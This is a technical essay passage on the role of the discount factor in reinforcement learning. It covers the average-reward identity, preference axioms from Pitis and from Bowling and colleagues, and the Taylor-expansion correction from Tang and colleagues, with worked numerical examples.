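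By the usual definition, an optimal policy has the highest discounted value in every state at once. Such a policy exists if the agent can represent every possible policy. In large problems it can't, because it has to use a compact approximation such as a neural network.

Suppose a robot can't distinguish room A from room B, so it has to choose buttons the same way in both. The left button gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The right button gives 0 in A and 2 in B. Whatever the robot does, it is in A on the next step with probability 0.9. At a discount of 0.5, always pressing left has an expected discounted return of 1.9 starting from A and 0.9 starting from B, while always pressing right has 0.2 from A and 2.2 from B. Neither policy, nor any random mixture of the two, is best from both rooms.

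To choose between policies, the designer needs a single number for each, such as a weighted average of its values over states. The expected return J(π) is one such average, weighted by the starting distribution. Naik and colleagues reject this weighting for continuing tasks because it gives too much importance to the start of the task, and the agent may never see its starting states again. They prefer to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run.

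With those weights, the discount no longer affects the ranking. Let d(s) be the long-run share of steps that a policy spends in state s, r(s) its expected reward there, and P(s, s′) the probability that it moves from s to s′. The shares don't change from one step to the next, so

Σₛ d(s)P(s, s′) = d(s′).

The Bellman equation for the policy's discounted values is

v(s) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s, s′)v(s′).

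Multiply this by d(s) and add over all states. The reward terms add up to the gain g, and by the equation for the shares, the last term becomes γ times the weighted average of v. Therefore

Σₛ d(s)v(s) = g + γ Σₛ d(s)v(s), so Σₛ d(s)v(s) = g/(1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so this average ranks policies by their gain whatever the discount, even at 0. In the two-room example, the average for the left button is 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is its gain of 0.9 divided by 1 − γ = 0.5. Section 10.4 of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the same result. On this view, the discount is a setting of the algorithm and not part of the objective.

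The result doesn't require exponential discounting. If a reward t steps away has weight wₜ and the weights sum to a finite number W, the average is gW. This condition excludes hyperbolic weights, whose sum is infinite.

The harmless reward changes are therefore the same as in the average-reward setting, so a designer has to leave the discount out of a shaping term even if the algorithm discounts rewards.

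### What the identity does not settle

Naik and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses between a loop that pays 1 immediately and a loop that pays 2 after a delay. Suppose both loops take five steps and the reward of 2 arrives on the fifth. The table compares the policies that always choose the same loop:

| Measure | Pays 1 at once | Pays 2 on the fifth step |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the choice, discount 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.13 |
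| Value averaged over the loop, discount 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Value at the choice, discount 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 |
| Value averaged over the loop, discount 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| Gain | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The averaged values favour the larger reward at both discounts, but the values at the choice itself favour the immediate reward when the discount is below about 0.84. Common algorithms such as Q-learning compare values at the choice, so with a discount of 0.5, Q-learning would learn to take the immediate reward and earn half the possible gain. Naik and colleagues point out that the discount then "actually changes the problem being solved", so the identity doesn't justify an arbitrary discount in Q-learning. The identity applies only to an algorithm that maximises the long-run average of the values and accounts for how changing the policy changes the weights.

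The identity also depends on weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. With fixed weights, the discount generally matters. Naik and colleagues accept that other weights could be useful in some applications, but they object that the designer would have to give the agent this extra information. That objection is weak when the weights are the starting distribution, which is already part of the usual definition of an MDP. Their better objection to using the starting distribution is that the start of a long task deserves no special importance.

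The start matters in some tasks, but the long-run average ignores any one-off decision whose consequences end, such as the grower's choice with a single fruit. Naik and colleagues limit their claim to continuing tasks and use the total reward per episode for tasks that end, but they would also treat very long episodes as continuing. A designer who treats a long episode this way has to check that nothing important happens only once.

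Raising the discount towards 1 would in theory make an ordinary discounted algorithm maximise the average reward, since a Blackwell-optimal policy does so. In practice, Naik and colleagues argue, the required discount depends on the unknown environment, and most algorithms become less stable as the discount approaches 1. They recommend maximising the average reward directly.

The two approaches may be closer in practice than this suggests. *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning* analyses methods that estimate a policy's values from successive predictions, using weighted sums of fixed features. As the discount factor approaches 1, the discounted estimates approach the average-reward ones. The two methods also learn in similar ways if the constant feature, which is the same in every state, is suitably scaled. This fits the finding that subtracting the average reward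 removes much of the difficulty of high discount factors. Part of the instability may therefore come from how an algorithm handles the large constant in its values.

### Deriving a discount from preferences

Another approach is to start with what a rational agent prefers and work out what kind of discounting follows. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, considers preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a plan for everything the agent will do afterwards. There are seven axioms. Four come from the expected utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee that a utility function U represents the agent's preferences over gambles by its expected value, and that U is unique up to a positive factor and an added constant. The other three concern time:

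- Two plans that produce the same process from a state are equally good there.
- The agent ranks plans for what to do after an action the same way just before the action as just after it.
- Following a plan for n steps and then switching to another has a utility that approaches that of following the first plan forever as n grows.

Fix a state s and an action a, and let Π be any plan for the steps after a. Before acting, the agent ranks these plans by U(s, aΠ), the utility of taking a and then following Π. After acting, it ranks them by E[U(s′, Π)]. The second of the time axioms makes the two rankings agree, including their rankings of gambles. Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so

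U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)].

The constant is the reward and the factor is the discount. Each combination of state and action has its own reward and discount, and no axiom requires the discount to be the same everywhere.

A constant discount restricts which preferences a reward function can express. If an agent delays a plan by staying where it is for one step, a constant discount γ multiplies the plan's advantage over staying forever by γ. Suppose that on one path staying forever is worth 50, leaving now is worth 80, and leaving one step later is worth 77. The advantage falls from 30 to 27, a factor of 0.9. On another path, staying forever is worth 0, leaving now is worth 90, and leaving one step later is worth 72, a factor of 0.8. No constant discount fits both paths, although nothing about these preferences seems irrational.

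Pitis gives an example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump to a lower path but can't climb back. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that involve jumping, then fits the agent's best behaviour with a three-state MDP at a discount of 0.9. In this MDP, the low path has a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The same problem occurs at every constant discount below 1.

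The discount may even exceed 1 for some actions, as long as later rewards are discounted in the long run. Earlier theorists ruled this out by requiring every imaginable trajectory to have bounded utility, including one that repeats a single action in a single state forever. Pitis replies that an agent has no reason to value impossible trajectories, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same opening move repeatedly.

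### The axiom that governs discounting

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) asks when a goal can be expressed as maximising a cumulative reward. The agent's preferences are over gambles on finite histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and are defined without reference to any environment.

The four axioms of expected utility theory already give a utility u for each history. We could define the reward for a step as the change in u, but this reward might depend on everything that came before. To get a reward that depends only on the latest transition, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called Temporal γ-Indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that for every transition t and all gambles A and B,

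u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Putting t first multiplies the difference in value between any two futures by a number γ(t) that doesn't depend on the futures. Under the axiom, the agent is indifferent between two gambles. In one, it gets t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B. The other is the same with A and B swapped.

They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that

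u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h. If γ(t) is always 1, the agent maximises total or average reward. A constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a value of 0 ends an episode. The preferences decide which of these cases applies, so on this account the designer doesn't choose a discount separately.

The axiom also suggests a way to measure the discount. In the axiom, let t be one step of waiting, A a ripe fruit and B an unripe one. Suppose a grower chooses between two gambles. The first gives her the ripe fruit after the wait with probability p, and otherwise the unripe fruit at once. The second gives her the unripe fruit after the wait with probability p, and otherwise the ripe fruit at once. If she is indifferent between them at some p, her discount is (1 − p)/p. For example, her discount is about 0.9 if she is indifferent at p = 0.526, and about 0.4 if she is indifferent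 at p = 0.714.

The answers to these questions can identify the discount. The behaviour of a single agent in a single environment can't, because an observer can rewrite the reward to make any discount fit the agent's policy. The answers also determine the reward up to a positive scale factor, so even potential shaping can change the preferences. These preferences compare finite histories that stop in different places, and shaping adds a leftover amount that depends on where each history stops, as it does in episodes that end with a nonzero potential.

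### How far preferences can settle it

In practice, the designer would need very precise answers. Pitis notes that raising a discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10%. In the grower's gambles, the break-even probabilities for these discounts are 0.5025 and 0.5023, and few people could tell the two gambles apart. The discount also depends on the length of a step, just as a monthly interest rate differs from a yearly one. Pitis suggests asking instead about long-run accumulations, such as how often the agent should expect to visit each state, which don't have these problems.

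Some reasonable goals break the axioms. For example, if an agent should take different actions in two successive states, then after either action it should prefer the other. The first action can therefore reverse the agent's preference between the same two futures, which multiplying their values by γ(t) can't do unless γ(t) is negative. Bowling and colleagues also show that goals with a constraint, such as maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another at zero or above, can violate the standard axioms of independence and continuity. Penalising variable returns can break the new axiom, but the designer can fix this by letting the reward depend on past rewards.

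Bowling and colleagues compare their axiom with a simpler one by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, which requires A to be at least as good as B exactly when t followed by A is at least as good as t followed by B. They state that the two are equivalent, given the standard axioms, if γ(t) can be any nonnegative number. Strictly, the equivalence requires γ(t) to be positive, because after a transition with a discount of 0 the agent is indifferent between all futures. The simpler axiom therefore excludes tasks that end an episode with a discount of 0.

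To extend preferences from histories to policies, Bowling and colleagues also assume that the agent prefers one policy to another if the first policy's histories are better at every length beyond some point. This leaves some pairs of policies unranked. For example, if γ is always 1, a policy that earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on has a total that alternates between 1 and 0, so it never stays above or below the total of a policy that earns 0.5 once. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) separates assumptions of this kind from the axioms and leaves the search for alternatives to future work.

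Human behaviour often violates the axioms, for example in the preference reversals of hyperbolic discounting. Bowling and colleagues reply that their theorem concerns the goals people express, and that people may act inconsistently while pursuing a consistent goal. This reply works for a designer who can state a goal carefully, but it is less help to an observer who must infer the goal from behaviour alone.

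Pitis also shows how to keep a constant discount, proving that for any γ from 0 up to 1, exactly one reward gives the optimal policy and its alternatives their true utilities. That reward is R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)], where U* is the utility of acting optimally after the current step. This is the same rewriting that makes a chosen policy best at any discount, and it too can misrank worse policies. Someone can therefore choose a constant discount freely only if they need just the best policy and already know the optimal utilities.

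### Training at one discount and scoring at another

Many practitioners treat the discount as a setting to tune. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) observe in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that most applications score the total undiscounted reward, although the algorithms train with a discount. On many simulated robots, the usual training discount is 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps, while the score covers 1,000 steps. If a robot could give up 200 points now to earn one extra point on each of the next 1,000 steps, its score would rise by 800. At a discount of 0.99, the extra points are worth only about 100 now, so a robot maximizing discounted reward should refuse the trade.

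Tang and colleagues report that training at 0.999, the obvious remedy, rarely works well. High discounts make estimates of the return noisier and can make the differences between actions small compared with the values. They instead estimate values at a low discount γ and correct them towards a higher discount γ′.

As in the earlier rewriting of rewards, a policy's value V′ at γ′ equals its value at the lower discount γ when each reward includes a bonus of (γ′ − γ)E[V′(s′)]. Because the bonus depends on the unknown V′, the method first approximates it using the low-discount value V. It then adds the total bonus, discounted at γ, to V and repeats the calculation with the new estimate.

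For a job that pays 1 per step forever, V is 100 at a discount of 0.99 and V′ is 1,000 at 0.999. The first bonus is 0.009 × 100 = 0.9 per step, which is worth 90 at the lower discount and brings the estimate to 190. Each further correction is 0.9 times the one before, so ten corrections give about 686, and a hundred give almost exactly 1,000. In general, if rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the error after K corrections is at most

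((γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ))^(K+1) × R_max/(1 − γ′),

and the job reaches this bound.

With sampled data, each correction also adds noise. In a random environment with 10 states, Tang and colleagues used discounts of 0.2 and 0.8 and found that the error first fell and then rose slightly as they added corrections. Fewer corrections worked best when the original estimates were noisier.

They modified PPO, an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and trained it on simulated robots with five random seeds per method. They scored every agent by its undiscounted reward over 1,000 steps. Plain PPO generally did worse with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99. Adding one correction generally made it learn faster, reach a higher score or vary less between runs. The gain depended on careful tuning, since the best version gave the corrected estimate a weight of only 0.01. They tuned the learning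 rate for plain PPO and kept it fixed for the other versions, which if anything favoured plain PPO.

The discount in such programs often doesn't define a discounted objective even during training. An update that increases discounted return should multiply the contribution of step t by γᵗ, which at γ = 0.99 is less than 0.01 by step 500. Most implementations leave this factor out, so they use the discount to estimate values but weight every step equally in the update. Tang and colleagues explain why this can still work by writing the undiscounted return as a weighted sum, over the states the policy visits, of values computed with a lower discount factor. Changing the policy changes both the values and how often it visits each state, but the usual update includes only the change in values. It is therefore part of the gradient of the undiscounted return, but not the gradient of either the discounted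 or the undiscounted return.

These results support training with a different discount from the one used for scoring. They don't show that the task itself has no discount, because Tang and colleagues needed a score to compare settings, and that score has a discount of 1 and a limit of 1,000 steps. The tuning view thus depends on a separate, already specified objective.

The effect of the training discount depends on the task. Suppose a language model writes an answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time and receives a single score at the end. If all answers had the same length, any discount above 0 would rank them in the same order. If lengths vary, a discount of 0.999 per token multiplies the score of a 1,000-token answer by 0.37 and that of a 200-token answer by 0.82. A 200-token answer that scores 0.5 then has a discounted score of 0.41, which is higher than the 0.37 for a 1,000-token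 answer with a perfect score of 1. Someone who scores answers without a discount but trains with one has therefore introduced a preference for shorter answers, even if unintentionally.

### Publishing, reusing and learning rewards

The four views lead to different practices:

| View of the discount | Publishing a reward | Reusing it | Learning one from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the objective | Give γ, the length of a step and the rule for endings | Keep γ, or rebuild all shaping terms for a new one | State the assumed γ with the result |
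| Solution method for endless tasks | State that the aim is the highest average reward | Remove shaping terms that contain a discount | Expect to recover the reward only up to constants and potential differences |
| Fixed by preferences | Give a discount for every transition | Keep these discounts together with the reward | Ask about timing and gambles as well as outcomes |
| Tuning parameter | Give the scoring rule, and report the training γ separately | Choose a new γ by the published score | Test the learned reward under the scoring rule |

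Publishing the length of a step matters because the discount applies per step. If a controller that acts ten times a second uses a discount of 0.99, one that acts twenty times a second needs √0.99, or about 0.995, to discount future rewards at the same rate per second. Any reward given for each step of elapsed time also needs to be halved.

A designer can also build the discount into the rewards. Bowling and colleagues describe two ways to instruct a separate learning agent. The designer can supply rewards and discounts as two signals, or multiply each reward by the discounts so far and let the agent add up the results. They choose the second because it keeps the standard interface between agent and environment. With a discount of 0.9, the grower would receive 1.8 for the ripe fruit instead of 2. If her own algorithm then applied a discount of 0.5, the fruit would be worth only 0.9 and she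 would pick too early, although the original rewards would have left her indifferent at 0.5. Anyone who reuses such rewards needs to know that they are already discounted.

Tuning the discount is safest when someone wrote the reward directly, without reference to any discount. A reward that includes a shaping term depends on the discount used in that term, and a reward inferred from behaviour depends on the discount that the observer assumed.
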